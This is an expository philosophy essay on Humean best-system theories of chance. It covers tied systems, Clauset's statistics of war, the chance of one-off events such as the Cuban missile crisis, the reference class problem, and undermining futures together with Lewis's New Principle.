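Their argument doesn't depend on Humeanism. It starts from six requirements on chance that Jonathan Schaffer had used to argue that chance and determinism are incompatible. They connect chance to credence, possibility, the future, laws, causes and the intrinsic features of a situation. None of them implies that chances summarise the mosaic, so someone who believes in propensities could accept the argument too.

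An opponent can still say that anyone who learned that the number started at 1.1 should bet on 9, whatever language she was using before. List and Pivato here claim only that if we are working at the higher level, we must stick to it. This shows that higher-level chances are coherent, but it leaves open when we should work at that level.

The branching also doesn't determine the size of the chances. If there were many such systems and their starting numbers were evenly spread, a quarter of those with the history 1, 2, 4 would go to 7 next, half to 8 and a quarter to 9. The best system for whole numbers could then use those proportions as chances. If there were only one such system, its higher-level history would still branch, but there would be no proportions to summarise. The missile crisis is more like this single system. In the language of states and governments, what had happened by 16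 October 1962 was presumably compatible with both war and peace. List and Pivato's argument therefore removes determinism as an objection to a chance of war, but it doesn't establish the size of that chance.

### When several systems tie

Even with a fixed vocabulary, there may not be the clearly best system that Lewis hoped for. Beisbart argues that there is none in statistical mechanics, and that statistical mechanics therefore has no Humean chances. Each time we halve the region over which the Mentaculus spreads its probability, the gain in fit roughly cancels the loss in simplicity, so a long series of systems may be almost equally good.

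Dardashti, Glynn and colleagues (2014), in *Unsharp Humean Chances in Statistical Physics*, accept that there may be no clearly best system but reject his conclusion. They propose that when systems tie, the chance consists of all their probabilities. It is a single number where the tied systems agree, as they may about a tritium atom, and a range where they disagree. If one tied system gives an event a probability of 10%, another gives it 30% and the others fall in between, the chance is 10–30%. Anyone who knew this and had no inadmissible evidence should not have a credence outside that range.

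Luke Fenton-Glynn, the "Glynn" of that paper, develops the idea further in *Unsharp Best System Chances* (2014). He argues that there is no uniquely correct measure of simplicity or strength, and no correct way to weigh one against the other, so a tie for best system of our world is plausible and some of our world's chances are unsharp.

If several equally good systems assign different probabilities to war in the Cuban missile crisis, it is sensible to treat the chance as a range. Saying that it was between 2% and 30% is more honest than choosing a number in the middle, though it is of limited use to anyone who has to make a decision. But this approach has an odd consequence when most of the systems assign no probability. In *Imprecise Best System Chances* (2017), Fenton-Glynn says that an event's chance is undefined if none of the tied systems gives it a probability, and precise if only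 one does. So if ten systems tied and only one assigned a probability to war, the chance of war would be precise, even though nine equally good systems gave it no probability. It might be better to treat the missing probabilities as a reason to doubt that there is a definite chance.

### A candidate from the history of war

History already has a large vocabulary, with terms such as "state", "alliance", "crisis" and "revolution". To have chances of its own, it also needs some simple rules, stated in those terms, that summarise much of what happened. The statistics of war are one of the more promising sources of such rules.

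In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Science Advances, 2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which includes only wars that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset asked whether the "long peace" since the Second World War shows that large wars have become less likely, or whether an unchanging process would occasionally produce such a quiet period.

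His model has one rule for when wars begin and another for how large they are. Wars begin at random at a constant average rate of one every 1.91 years. Their sizes don't depend on their dates, and above about 7,000 battle deaths they follow a power law, a curve on which multiplying the size by a given factor always divides the frequency by the same amount. The proportion of these wars that kill at least x people is

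(x / 7,061)^(−0.53).

So about 30% of wars that kill at least 10,000 people in battle also kill at least 100,000, and about 30% of those kill at least a million. Clauset estimated the exponent as 1.53 ± 0.07, and subtracting 1 gives the 0.53 in the formula. The uncertainty has more effect on estimates for larger increases in deaths. About 2.6% of wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths reach ten million, but the figure could be anywhere from 1.6% to 4.2% within that margin.

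Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. In his simulations, an unchanging process often produced quiet periods like the second one, even though the drop looks like a big improvement. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

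The best-system method gives a similar answer. Using two rates for large wars, one up to 1939 and one afterwards, makes their dates about 3.3 times as probable as a single rate does. That shortens the description of the dates by less than two bits, but stating a second rate and the date of the change takes more than two. On these figures, the best system for wars would keep the single rate.

Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård challenged the idea of an unchanging process in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020). They modelled the sizes of all the wars in the data set instead of concentrating on the largest, and looked for a date when the distribution changed. They found some evidence of a change for the better, most probably around 1950. If they are right, a good summary needs two size distributions, and Clauset's model overstates the chance that a war today will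 become very large. Past wars alone can't settle the question for a Humean, because the best system also has to summarise future wars.

If something like Clauset's model belongs in the best system for wars, that system includes a rate for wars of a given size. There were 24 large wars in 181 years, so the chance that at least one begins in a given decade is about 73%. With sampling error in a count of 24, the chance could be anywhere from about 65% to 80%. If the pattern is stable, this is also a chance in Hoefer's sense, because years and decades are recurring set-ups.

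The model also gives chances to wars larger than any that have occurred, much as Lewis's curve gave a chance to a particle with a unique energy. But Lewis's curve was supported by immense numbers of particles, while this one is supported by fewer than a hundred wars, the largest of which, the Second World War, had about 17 million battle deaths. The curve also can't continue forever, because an exponent below 2 would make the average size of a war infinite, and the world's population is finite. Other curves that drop off sooner might fit the same wars about as well. From these data, a Humean could claim at most a wide range of chances for a war that killed a billion people.

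The model is even less informative about a particular war. It assigns a chance of about 4% to a new interstate war beginning somewhere in the world in October 1962, the same as in any other month. One did begin that month, between China and India. The model doesn't distinguish that war from a war over Cuba, because its vocabulary covers only wars, dates and deaths. President Kennedy knew about the missiles in Cuba, so he had good reason to ignore the 4%. To give him a more useful probability, a system would need a term for crises like his, and there would have to be enough such crises to show how often they end in war.

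## Where the chance of a one-off event could come from

If a one-off event has a chance strictly between 0 and 1, a Humean has to get that chance from a pattern that includes other events, because a candidate for best system gains nothing by adding a probability for one event alone. Lewis, Loewer and Albert, and Hoefer can all accept this, but they disagree about how far the wider patterns reach.

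### Why a clause for one event doesn't pay

Suppose nothing in a system bears on whether the missile crisis ends in war, and someone proposes adding a clause that gives war a chance of 0.1.

| What the system contains about the crisis | Fit if there is a war | Fit if there is peace | Added length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| A 0.1 chance of war | Falls to a tenth | Falls to nine tenths | One clause |
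| A true report of the outcome | Unchanged | Unchanged | One clause |

On Lewis's rules, a system that doesn't assign a chance to an event loses no fit, whatever happens. Adding the 0.1 clause therefore reduces fit and makes the system longer, however the crisis ends. The clause adds a little strength, since Lewis counts information about chances as well as outcomes. But a true report of the outcome adds at least as much strength, is no longer, and doesn't reduce fit. The report gives what happened a chance of 1, so it only records the event. Even the report is rarely worth including, because a system that included every such fact would become a chronicle.

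When similar events repeat, assigning them a chance can simplify the description. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar events happen, in no discernible order. Recording which ones happened takes about 464 binary digits, but a single line can give each event a chance of 0.1. That line is much shorter than the record but fits much worse, so simplicity trades off against fit. The outcome of a single event can be stated as briefly as its chance, so assigning a chance gains no simplicity.

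Hoefer measures strength by how many kinds of phenomena a system covers, so adding a clause about the crisis that sets the chance at 0.1 would make the system stronger. But a clause that sets it at 0.3 would add just as much strength. The single outcome may fit one of these numbers better than the other, but it fits 0 or 1 better still.

### The beginning of the universe

The past hypothesis looks like an exception, since it is a clause about one fact, the universe's low-entropy beginning. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) explains why it is worthwhile, using the examples of unmelted ice, contracted gas and fresh bananas, which all begin in a low-entropy state and very probably move to a higher one. We could postulate a separate low-entropy beginning for each of them, but a single condition on the whole universe replaces all of these postulates. A clause about Cuba has no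 comparable consequences.

The past hypothesis also doesn't give the beginning an intermediate chance. It simply states what the beginning was like, and that statement is extremely informative. Callender argues that this special beginning needs no explanation, and that positing an "improbable" starting condition isn't always a serious problem for a theory.

The statistical postulate is a harder case because it does assign probabilities to the possible microstates of something that happened only once. But the exact starting microstate would take far too long to state, and everything that happens later follows from it. The outcome of a war can be stated briefly, and it doesn't determine everything that happens afterward.

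Some Humeans doubt that even the universe's low-entropy beginning belongs in the best system. Dorst, in *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?*, reports Lewis's suggestion that initial conditions might belong to the best system without being laws, but Dorst himself leaves the past hypothesis out. He argues that an efficient summary of the universe isn't much use to anyone living in it, since knowing the average size of galaxies won't help you find your way around. He prefers a system that helps creatures like us infer much more from the information we have, and thinks that such a system needs a version of the statistical postulate but not the past hypothesis. If he is right, a single fact has to meet an even higher standard to be included in the best system than Loewer and Albert suppose.

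### Extending a general law

A rare event can get a chance from a law that contains a variable and so covers values that hardly ever occur, as in Lewis's example of unobtainium. Hoefer's more everyday example is a couple's chance of having a blue-eyed child if they have a baby. In the simplest textbook model of eye colour, two brown-eyed parents who each carry one gene for blue eyes have a 25% chance of having a blue-eyed child. (The real genetics are more complicated.) The couple may have only one baby, but the rule about genes summarises what happens in millions of other families.

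The law has to be well supported near the value in question. Suppose that cables carrying one, two and three tonnes snap on about 1%, 2% and 3% of occasions. One rule adds a percentage point for each tonne. Another treats each tonne as a separate 1% risk, so the chance of snapping under x tonnes is

1 − 0.99^x.

At three tonnes, the rules give a 3% and a 2.97% chance of snapping, and it would take over a million trials to tell them apart. Now suppose that just once in history, a cable carries 50 tonnes. The rules give it a 50% and a 39% chance of snapping. Since neither the common cases nor this single outcome does much to distinguish the rules, the choice depends almost entirely on which rule is simpler.

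A law can supply a fairly definite chance for a one-off event if the event differs from common ones only in the value of a variable, and if that value isn't far outside the usual range. Nobody has found a law of this sort for political crises. We can count the missiles on each side, but no known formula relates their number to the chance of war.

### Symmetry, with frequencies behind it

A wheel with 234 equal slots can have a chance of 1/234 for each slot even if nobody spins it more than once. But symmetry alone isn't enough to fix a chance, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed with the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. The probability that a cube's side is no longer than 1 centimetre is 1/2 if every length is equally probable, 1/4 if every face area from 0 to 4 square centimetres is equally probable, and 1/8 if every volume from 0 to 8 cubic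 centimetres is.

Hoefer regards such conflicts as the critical weakness of classical probability, which gave outcomes equal probabilities whenever there was no reason to favour one of them. He thinks a best system avoids the difficulty because the mosaic shows which symmetry to use. If similar factories produce cubes of all lengths about equally often, the answer is ½.

Frequencies can also correct an assumption of symmetry that looks obvious. Hoefer mentions work by Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery which suggests that a coin toss isn't symmetrical even if the coin's two faces are, because the chance of heads depends slightly on which side faces up at the start. The effect changes the chance by no more than 0.01.

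Assigning equal chances to outcomes requires a device that is symmetric between those outcomes, and enough similar devices to confirm the symmetry. A war meets neither condition. If we give war and peace equal probability, war gets 1/2, but if we divide the possibilities equally among nuclear war, conventional war and peace, war gets 2/3. We have no collection of similar devices from which to learn which division to prefer.

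### A chain of common steps

Some events are rare only because several ordinary things have to happen in succession. Hoefer counts as chances both the basic probabilities of set-ups and whatever follows from them by logic and probability theory. A sequence of common steps can therefore have a chance even if the whole sequence occurs only once.

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of a storm at a certain harbour on a winter night when a ship is due. Such storms have a 0.2 chance of putting out the harbour light, and a ship that enters in a storm without the light has a 0.1 chance of running aground. The chance that all three things happen is

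0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

This holds even if no ship has ever run aground there, but each number after the first must be the chance of that step given the earlier ones. If the storms that put out the light are also the roughest, the chance of running aground in them may be 0.3, which would raise the product to 0.03. The calculation also covers only one way of running aground. The total chance of a wreck has to include others, such as a drunken helmsman running the ship aground in fair weather.

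Now suppose that storms never put out the light, and it goes dark only if the keeper abandons his post. On Hoefer's account, this decision may have no chance, just as there is typically no chance that you will decide to toss a coin. If p stands for the missing number, the product is

0.5 × p × 0.1 = 0.05p.

Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, we can infer from the known chances only that the result lies between 0 and 0.05. There may be just one best system, which leaves out one of the steps, so this range isn't an imprecise chance of the kind that tied best systems produce.

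Someone who knows the keeper might think he is 20% likely to leave, and so arrive at 0.01 again. This 0.01 is a credence, because it depends on the 20%, which is itself a credence. Someone else might think the keeper a coward, put the figure at 60% and get 0.03. One of them may have better evidence about his character, but no fact about chance makes either of them right.

The range is still useful when the known steps are improbable. Anyone who accepts these two chances but gives this sequence a 20% probability is mistaken. If the known steps had chances of 0.9 and 0.8, the range would run from 0 to 0.72 and rule out very little. Many of the important steps in the missile crisis were decisions by Kennedy, Khrushchev and their officers, so a chain would have several gaps.

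Loewer and Albert's account has no gaps to fill, because their distribution gives the keeper's decision a chance like any other physical event. Lewis's account has none either if the fundamental laws are chancy and apply to keepers. Hoefer can actually find out the chances of storms and groundings from records, but he has to accept that many chains are incomplete.

### Many descriptions, many rates

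On 12 April 1981, the space shuttle *Columbia* took off for the first time, with two astronauts on board. What was the chance that they would be killed? Shuttles flew 135 missions, and the crews died on two of them, a rate of about 1.5%. By the end of 2020, nine types of spacecraft had carried people into orbit. The pilot of one of these, the Soviet Soyuz, died on its first crewed flight, so the rate for first crewed flights was one in nine, or about 11%. *Columbia*'s first flight is the only one that belongs to both groups.

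This is the reference class problem. It is usually treated as a problem for frequentism, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide reasoning and decisions. A theory that permits any consistent set of credences can avoid the problem, but it provides no guidance about *Columbia*.

Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is which of the many numbers is the event's real probability. He thinks we can dissolve it by treating probability as a relation between an event and a condition, much as distance is a relation between two places. The probability of disaster given a shuttle flight and the probability of disaster given a first crewed flight can then both be correct. The epistemological problem, which Hájek concedes remains, is which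 of these probabilities an astronaut's family should use.

Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, considers choosing which conditions to base a probability on the most important practical problem in assigning probabilities. Before rolling two dice, she could use the probability of a double six given that the dice are fair, that the last roll was a double six, or that she has her fingers crossed. We have good reason to ignore the crossed fingers, because people have rolled dice with and without crossing them and it makes no difference, but we can't repeat *Columbia*'s first flight to test which of its conditions mattered.

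The traditional advice is to use the narrowest group with good statistics. This works when one group lies inside another, but shuttle flights and first crewed flights only overlap. Even with excellent statistics for two overlapping groups, we may be unable to infer anything about their common members. Suppose that 10% of a town's 1,000 miners and 4% of its 1,000 singers have a certain disease, and ten people belong to both groups. All ten could have the disease, or none of them, without changing either rate.

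### What each account does about it

Lewis's requirement of naturalness excludes artificial groups, such as one combining *Columbia*'s flight with a thousand losing lottery tickets. It doesn't settle whether to count shuttle flights or first crewed flights, since neither "shuttle" nor "first" names a property like mass or charge. But if the laws are chancy, Lewis doesn't have to choose, because a chance based on the world's complete history reflects every description true of the flight by the time of the launch.

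Loewer gets a similar result with less information. For any two regions of phase space, A and B, Ismael describes a general probability that a system picked at random from B is in A or heading there. "A shuttle flight" and "a first crewed flight" correspond to different regions B, so they give different probabilities. Loewer and Albert get their region B from the macrostate of the whole world. This choice isn't arbitrary, because it uses all the macroscopic facts instead of a favoured few, including the condition of every heat-resistant tile and rubber seal on the spacecraft.

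These are good answers to the metaphysical problem, but they don't help an engineer in 1981, who couldn't calculate either chance but still had to decide which records to consult.

Hoefer starts from the records and allows an event to have several correct chances. He accepts that a best system will sometimes keep only the better of two overlapping chances, but thinks general chances should often be kept alongside specific ones because they are easier to discover and apply in more situations. For his breast-cancer patient, the rate for the narrower group, women who had breast-fed, takes priority because the rate for all women would give poor predictions for a long series of such women.

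*Columbia* doesn't fit this pattern, because neither group lies within the other. Hoefer says his account reduces the problem "as much as it can be mitigated." Nine first flights are surely too few to show a stable pattern, and two disasters in 135 missions don't show much of one either. He may have to conclude that the flight as a whole had no defined chance of disaster. Engineers can try to get around this with a chain, because they can test a valve or a seal many times on the ground. But if nobody has ever exposed the seals to a real launch, the chain has a gap there.

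*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A hospital that gives each of 5,000 patients a probability of recovery can check whether about 70% of those it rated at 70% recover, then repeat the check for older patients or smokers and correct its method, but no such check is possible for a single space flight. This favours Hoefer's account for patients and trains, but the account offers little when there is only one case.

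### When the description is vague or unnatural

People describe historical events with words like "war" and "collapse", which have no sharp boundaries. Hoefer doesn't think vagueness prevents a set-up from having chances. "A fair coin is flipped decently well" is vague, but it clearly includes many tosses and excludes many others.

Vague outcomes are also harmless if few cases are borderline. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10,000 equal portions of microstates for October 1962 lead to war. If another 200 lead to a brief exchange of fire at sea, which some people would call a war, the chance of war is between 10% and 12%, depending on how we use the word. But vagueness can matter much more, for example if we ask for the chance of a "serious" war without saying how many deaths make a war serious. In Clauset's model of wars between states, the chance that at least one begins in a given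 decade is about 99.5% if we count wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and about 73% if we count only those with at least 26,625.

Unnatural descriptions raise a different difficulty, which also affects the past hypothesis. Dorst notes that "low entropy" is vague, and Callender and Cohen worry that it would be massively complex in the language of microphysics. Some Humeans reply that laws can refer to properties that aren't fundamental. The chance of a war needs no such defence on Lewis's account or Loewer and Albert's. A description of war in terms of particles would be extremely long, but it doesn't lengthen the laws, because the system doesn't have to mention war. On Hoefer's account, and in the special sciences, "war" has to appear in a rule, so wars have to show a pattern.

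Even an artificial event can get a chance from its parts. One example is the event that either a fair coin lands heads or the missile crisis ends in war. If war has a chance of 0.1 and the coin doesn't influence it, the combined event has a chance of 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1), or 0.55. If war has no defined chance, we can say only that the number must be between 0.5 and 1.

Descriptions written with hindsight need care. If we define the missile crisis as a confrontation that the superpowers settled peacefully, its chance of ending in war is trivially zero. Adding detail to the outcome also makes its chance smaller. Every order of a well-shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet the pack always ends up in one of them. A historian who calls the outbreak of the First World War wildly improbable may mean that Europe was unlikely to go to war at all in those years, or only that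 war was unlikely to start the way it did, after an archduke's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo.

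## Undermining: futures that would have made the chances different

If an event gets its chance from a wide pattern that extends into the future, then its chance depends partly on things that haven't happened yet and could turn out very differently. An undermining future has some chance of happening, but if it happened, the present chances would be different from what they are. Lewis rejected a Humean account of chance in 1980 because of such futures, and he later called chance the "big bad bug" in his philosophy.

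### Tritium that decays too soon

Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so a new atom's chance of decaying in its first ten minutes is about one in a million. The chance that a thousand new atoms all decay that quickly is about 10^−5970. Lewis imagined a future in which far more tritium atoms come into existence than have existed so far, and every one of them decays within minutes. The chance of that is smaller still, but it is greater than zero if the number of atoms is finite.

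If this happened, most of the tritium in history would have decayed within minutes. The best system would then almost certainly give tritium a much shorter half-life, and that would have been its half-life all along, including today. The half-life might stay the same, however, if a general law about nuclei survived even this. *What Chance Doesn't Know* (Bhogal and Hicks 2025) makes a similar point about coins. If a world also contains dice, roulette wheels and other sorts of coin, a strange run of results for one coin may not be enough to change its chance of heads.

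On a best-system account, today's half-life depends on how today's atoms fit into a much longer history. If an undermining future came about, the half-life would never have been 12.3 years, so the future atoms wouldn't be changing the past. Lewis wrote that the present "would never have been what it actually is." Similarly, whether the first shots of the Second World War in September 1939 began a world war depended on the following years. If the fighting had stopped within a week, they would never have been the first shots of a world war, but nobody would say that the ceasefire had changed the past.

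Lewis found undermining peculiar, but he didn't think this alone was a good reason to reject the account. The serious trouble comes from combining undermining with the Principal Principle, the rule that we should match our credences to the known chances.

### The contradiction, line by line

Let H be the history of the world so far, and let T be the true theory of chance, which gives tritium a half-life of 12.3 years. Let F be a complete description of a future in which tritium decays faster than T would lead us to expect.

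1. H and T imply that F has a small positive chance. Call it y, so P(F) = y.
2. By the Principal Principle, C(F given H and T) = P(F) = y.
3. On the best-system account, H and F together describe a whole mosaic, and T is not the theory of chance in its best system. So H, F and T can't all be true.
4. A reasonable person has no credence in an impossible combination, so C(F given H and T) = 0.
5. So y is both zero and greater than zero.

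An undermining future doesn't have to be this improbable. Vranas (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, considers a future that has a 60% chance of happening, but would have had a 55% chance if it happened. Someone who knew that its chance was 60% could infer that it wouldn't happen. Her credence in that future should therefore be zero, but the Principal Principle sets it at 60%.

The Principle also has an odd consequence for T itself, which *Humean Supervenience Rebugged* (Finn 2014) sets out. Anyone who takes H and T as given is certain of T, so if credence matches chance, the chance of T must be 1. Lewis once concluded that a theory of chance never has any chance of being false. But on a best-system account, T would be false if F happened, and F has some chance of happening.

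### The repair by Thau, Hall and Lewis

Lewis published his solution in 1994, in the same issue of *Mind* as papers by Michael Thau and Ned Hall, whose ideas he drew on. All three reject the second line of the argument because they think T isn't fully admissible evidence. For a Humean, T gives both the chances and some imprecise information about what will happen. For example, we can infer from T that most tritium atoms won't decay within minutes. *Humean Disillusion* (Ismael 2023) quotes Lewis's admission that on his analysis "information about present chances is inadmissible, because it reveals future history."

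If admissibility were all or nothing, nobody who knew the chances could use the Principal Principle. Lewis therefore allowed admissibility to come in degrees and to depend on the outcome in question. T is highly inadmissible evidence about F, because it rules F out. But T is almost perfectly admissible evidence about whether a particular tritium atom will decay this year, because one atom makes almost no difference to the half-life.

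The New Principle corrects for whatever information T contains:

C(A given H and T) = P(A given T).

The right-hand side is the chance of A supposing T is true, or P(A and T) / P(T). Hall's version allows any evidence E, admissible or not, so that C(A given E and T) = P(A given E and T). In *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, Meacham (2005) takes the two versions to be distinct, though people often treat them as the same. Bhogal and Hicks compare the procedure to calling a medical helpline, describing your rash, and following the advice for someone with that sort of rash.

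The contradiction disappears because T and F can't both be true. P(F given T) is therefore zero, and so is the credence under the New Principle.

To see how far this departs from the original rule, Lewis compared the two numbers:

P(A given T) / P(A).

This is the admissibility quotient. If it equals 1, the original Principle gives exactly the right credence. If it is more than 1, T makes A more credible than A's chance alone would. For an undermining future, the quotient is 0.

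### How large the correction is

Lewis calculated the quotient for a world in which chance is simply frequency. Suppose that each case of some kind has a 2/3 chance of success, and that T implies that exactly two thirds of 10,002 future cases succeed, which is 6,668 of them. Let A be the proposition that exactly three of the next four succeed. If the cases are independent, the chance of A is

P(A) = 4 × (2/3)^3 × (1/3) = 32/81, or about 0.39506.

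If we also take T as given, the next four cases are like four balls drawn from an urn of 6,668 white balls and 3,334 black ones, without putting any back. Each white ball drawn makes the next one slightly less likely to be white:

P(A given T) = 4 × (6,668 × 6,667 × 6,666 × 3,334) / (10,002 × 10,001 × 10,000 × 9,999), or about 0.39512.

The quotient is about 1.00015, so the original Principle is wrong by about one part in 7,000. This error is too small to notice in practice, but it is larger in smaller worlds.

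| Future cases | Successes implied by T | P(A) | P(A given T) | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,002 | 6,668 | 0.39506 | 0.39512 | 1.00015 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.395 | 0.453 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.395 | 0.533 | 1.35 |

With six cases, T implies four successes and two failures. There are 15 ways to choose which four of the six cases come next, and eight of these choices contain exactly three successes. Someone who knows T should therefore be about 53% confident of A, although its chance is about 40%. The chance that all of the next four cases succeed is about 20%, but someone who knows T should be only about 7% confident that they will. T also rules out three failures in the next four cases.

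If A is just the proposition that the next case succeeds, the quotient is exactly 1 in a world of any size. Four of the six cases succeed, so if you know nothing about which ones, your credence that the next case succeeds should be 4/6, which is also the chance that it does. The same holds for any single case in a series of fixed length, as long as you haven't seen any of the results.

Once you have seen some results, your credence may no longer match the chance. If the first four of the six cases succeed, T implies that the last two fail, so your credence that the fifth succeeds should be 0, though its chance is still 2/3. If there are 10,002 cases, four early successes reduce the credence only from 0.6667 to 0.6665.

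Simple frequentism exaggerates the problem because it makes T true only if the frequency exactly matches the chance. In the world of six cases, the chance of exactly four successes is about 33%, so the true theory of chance implies that it had only a 33% chance of being true. In a best system, the chance can differ slightly from the frequency. Suppose that in a world of 1,000 coin tosses, the best system would set the chance of heads at exactly ½ as long as 47% to 53% of the tosses landed heads. T would then have about a 95% chance of being true, and only futures that put the frequency outside that range would undermine it.

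### An event that ends the series

The result for a single unexamined case depends on the series having a fixed length, so it fails if the event ends the series. The following invented example, which isn't Lewis's, shows this.

People cross a rope bridge one at a time until it collapses, and nobody ever builds another. If chance is simply frequency and the bridge collapses at crossing k, there is one collapse in k crossings, so the chance of collapse at each crossing is 1/k. Suppose somebody knows T, which gives each crossing a 1/5 chance of collapse. Only one history is compatible with T: four safe crossings, then a collapse at the fifth.

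She should therefore have credence 0 that the bridge collapses at the first crossing and, once four people have crossed safely, credence 1 that it collapses at the fifth. Yet the chance of collapse is 1/5 at every crossing. The admissibility quotient is 0 for the first crossing and 5 for the fifth, so her credences would be badly wrong in both cases if she followed the original Principle.

The New Principle gives the right credences, but it doesn't help anyone who is about to cross. Anyone who knows T already knows when the bridge will collapse, and no one can learn T from the crossings until the bridge has collapsed. After four safe crossings, a frequentist can infer only that the chance is no more than 1/5.

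Pooling the bridge with similar ones removes most of the problem. Suppose there are m bridges, and people use each one until it collapses. A chance of 1/5 now implies m collapses in 5m crossings altogether. Every way of dividing the 5m crossings among the bridges is equally probable, so the credence that a particular bridge collapses at its first crossing should be

(m − 1) / (5m − 1).

| Number of bridges | Credence in collapse at a bridge's first crossing, given T | Credence in collapse at its fifth, given T and four safe crossings |
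|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 19.98% | 20% |

Adding just one bridge removes the certainty about the fifth crossing. The two bridges have ten crossings between them, and the other bridge must have at least one, so if this bridge has survived four, it can collapse at its fifth, sixth, seventh, eighth or ninth crossing with equal probability. The effect at the first crossing fades more slowly as bridges are added, but with 1,000 bridges it has almost disappeared.

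Pooling works only if the other series continue. If everyone abandons all the bridges because of the first collapse, the combined series contains just one collapse. T then fixes that collapse's position among all the crossings, and the problem returns.

The chance could also come from a wider pattern. Suppose the best system contains a law about how worn ropes break, which summarises the behaviour of millions of ropes in all sorts of uses, and this law gives each crossing a 1/5 chance of collapse. One broken rope hardly affects the law, so T is compatible with the bridge collapsing at the first crossing, the fifth or the fiftieth, and credence and chance agree almost exactly.

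Ismael argues that, in general, chances can't guide belief about an event if they depend too sensitively on that event. Usually the dependence is small enough to ignore, and she compares it to a speck of dust's gravitational pull on the Earth. The lone bridge is so misleading because its one collapse completely fixes the chance. A Humean who wants a usable chance for an event that ends its own series must therefore base that chance mostly on other facts.

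### Does P(A given T) have a value?

Finn argues that the chance of A given T, which the New Principle uses, is useless. Without the actual history, T doesn't give a single value for A's chance, only one for each possible history. If we instead treat the chance of A given T as a fraction, we need the chance of T. But the chance of T depends on the chances of particular events, and these depend on T, so Finn thinks the definition is circular. She concludes that chance and Lewis's Humean doctrine are incompatible, and takes this as evidence that chance doesn't exist.

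The missing history seems easy to supply, because P in the New Principle already stands for the chances at a time, after a particular history. The charge of circularity also looks too strong, since we can do the whole calculation in the world of six cases. T is true if and only if exactly four cases succeed. If each case has a 2/3 chance of success, the chance that T is true is 240/729, and the chance that T is true and exactly three of the first four cases succeed is 128/729. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of exactly three successes in the first four cases given T, which is 8/15, or about 53%. The mosaic determines which theory is true, and we then use that theory to calculate the chance of a mosaic of that sort.

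Finn also argues that if the future hasn't happened yet, nothing has settled what T is. She acknowledges that Lewis can avoid this problem by holding that future events are as real as past ones. Humeans who include the whole of time in the mosaic generally hold a similar view.

The chance of T is harder to determine in a realistic case, because nobody can list all the mosaics for which our own theory of chance would be best, and the standards for "best" are vague. Bhogal and Hicks cite the philosopher James Joyce's point that quantum mechanics gives probabilities for measurements but not for propositions such as "quantum mechanics is false". Physicists would have no reason to add probabilities for such propositions.

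Even if T has a chance, Bhogal and Hicks find the results strange when Lewis, Thau and Hall apply the New Principle. It seems natural that the chance of F, given that F's chance is y, is y. Bigelow, Collins and Pargetter, whose 1993 paper *The Big Bad Bug* is one of the main statements of the problem, defended this as a principle. Lewis has to reject it because he sets the chance of F given T at zero, even though T implies that F's chance is y.

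Bhogal and Hicks also object that the chances given T depend on whether a system is the whole universe. Given T, the chance of three successes in the first four of six trials is 53% if those six trials make up an entire world, but about 40% if they take place in our vast world. Physicists learn about the universe by studying small isolated systems, and their theories usually treat a system shielded from its surroundings the same as one that has none. Lewis could reply that the unconditional chance is 40% in both worlds. Only the information in T differs, because in the smaller world T describes just those six trials.

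### The basic chance principle

Bigelow, Collins and Pargetter also raised an objection that doesn't mention credence. According to their basic chance principle, if a proposition has a positive chance at some time, there must be a possible world in which

- the proposition is true,
- history up to that time is the same as in the actual world, and
- the proposition has the same chance at that time as in the actual world.

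Bigelow, Collins and Pargetter argued that if an event has some chance of happening, it should be possible for it to happen after the same past and with the same chance. If an atom has a 50% chance of decaying this year, for example, there should be a possible world with the same past in which it has that same chance and does decay this year. They thought this principle was partly constitutive of our concept of chance. Schaffer proposed a slightly stronger version, which also requires the two worlds to have the same laws.

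Bhogal and Hicks test the basic chance principle on a world that contains 10 million tosses of a fair coin and little else. The chance that every toss lands heads is about 10^−3,010,300, which is positive. But if every toss landed heads, the best system would include a law that coins always land heads. For a Humean, then, no possible world has both a fair coin and 10 million tosses of it that all land heads, so the basic chance principle is false. The New Principle doesn't solve this problem, because it is only a rule about what to believe.

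A Humean can still say that such a run is possible, because it happens in some world with the same history but different chances. The Humean has to give up the requirement that the chance stay the same, but only for futures large and strange enough to undermine it. A single atom's decay still satisfies every part of the principle. This loss seems tolerable if chances summarise events, but much worse if a chance is a power in the coin, since nothing about such a power prevents it from producing the same result every time.

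Another option is to deny that the run has any chance. Bhogal and Hicks read Gordon Belot's 2016 paper *Undermined* as arguing, in effect, that Humeans must do this. The tosses would then not be independent, because after a long enough run of heads the remaining tosses would have to include some tails. But according to the theory of fair coins, earlier tosses make no difference to later ones.

Bhogal and Hicks try to keep the basic chance principle by reading "possible" in it as "scientifically possible". Scientists take seriously every situation that their laws allow. For example, a physicist will consider a universe containing a single particle that obeys Newton's laws. On a best-system account such a universe is impossible, because a much simpler law would summarise the particle's movement equally well. Bhogal and Hicks call it scientifically possible but metaphysically impossible. They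 say the same about the world in which a fair coin always lands heads, so the principle holds on their reading.

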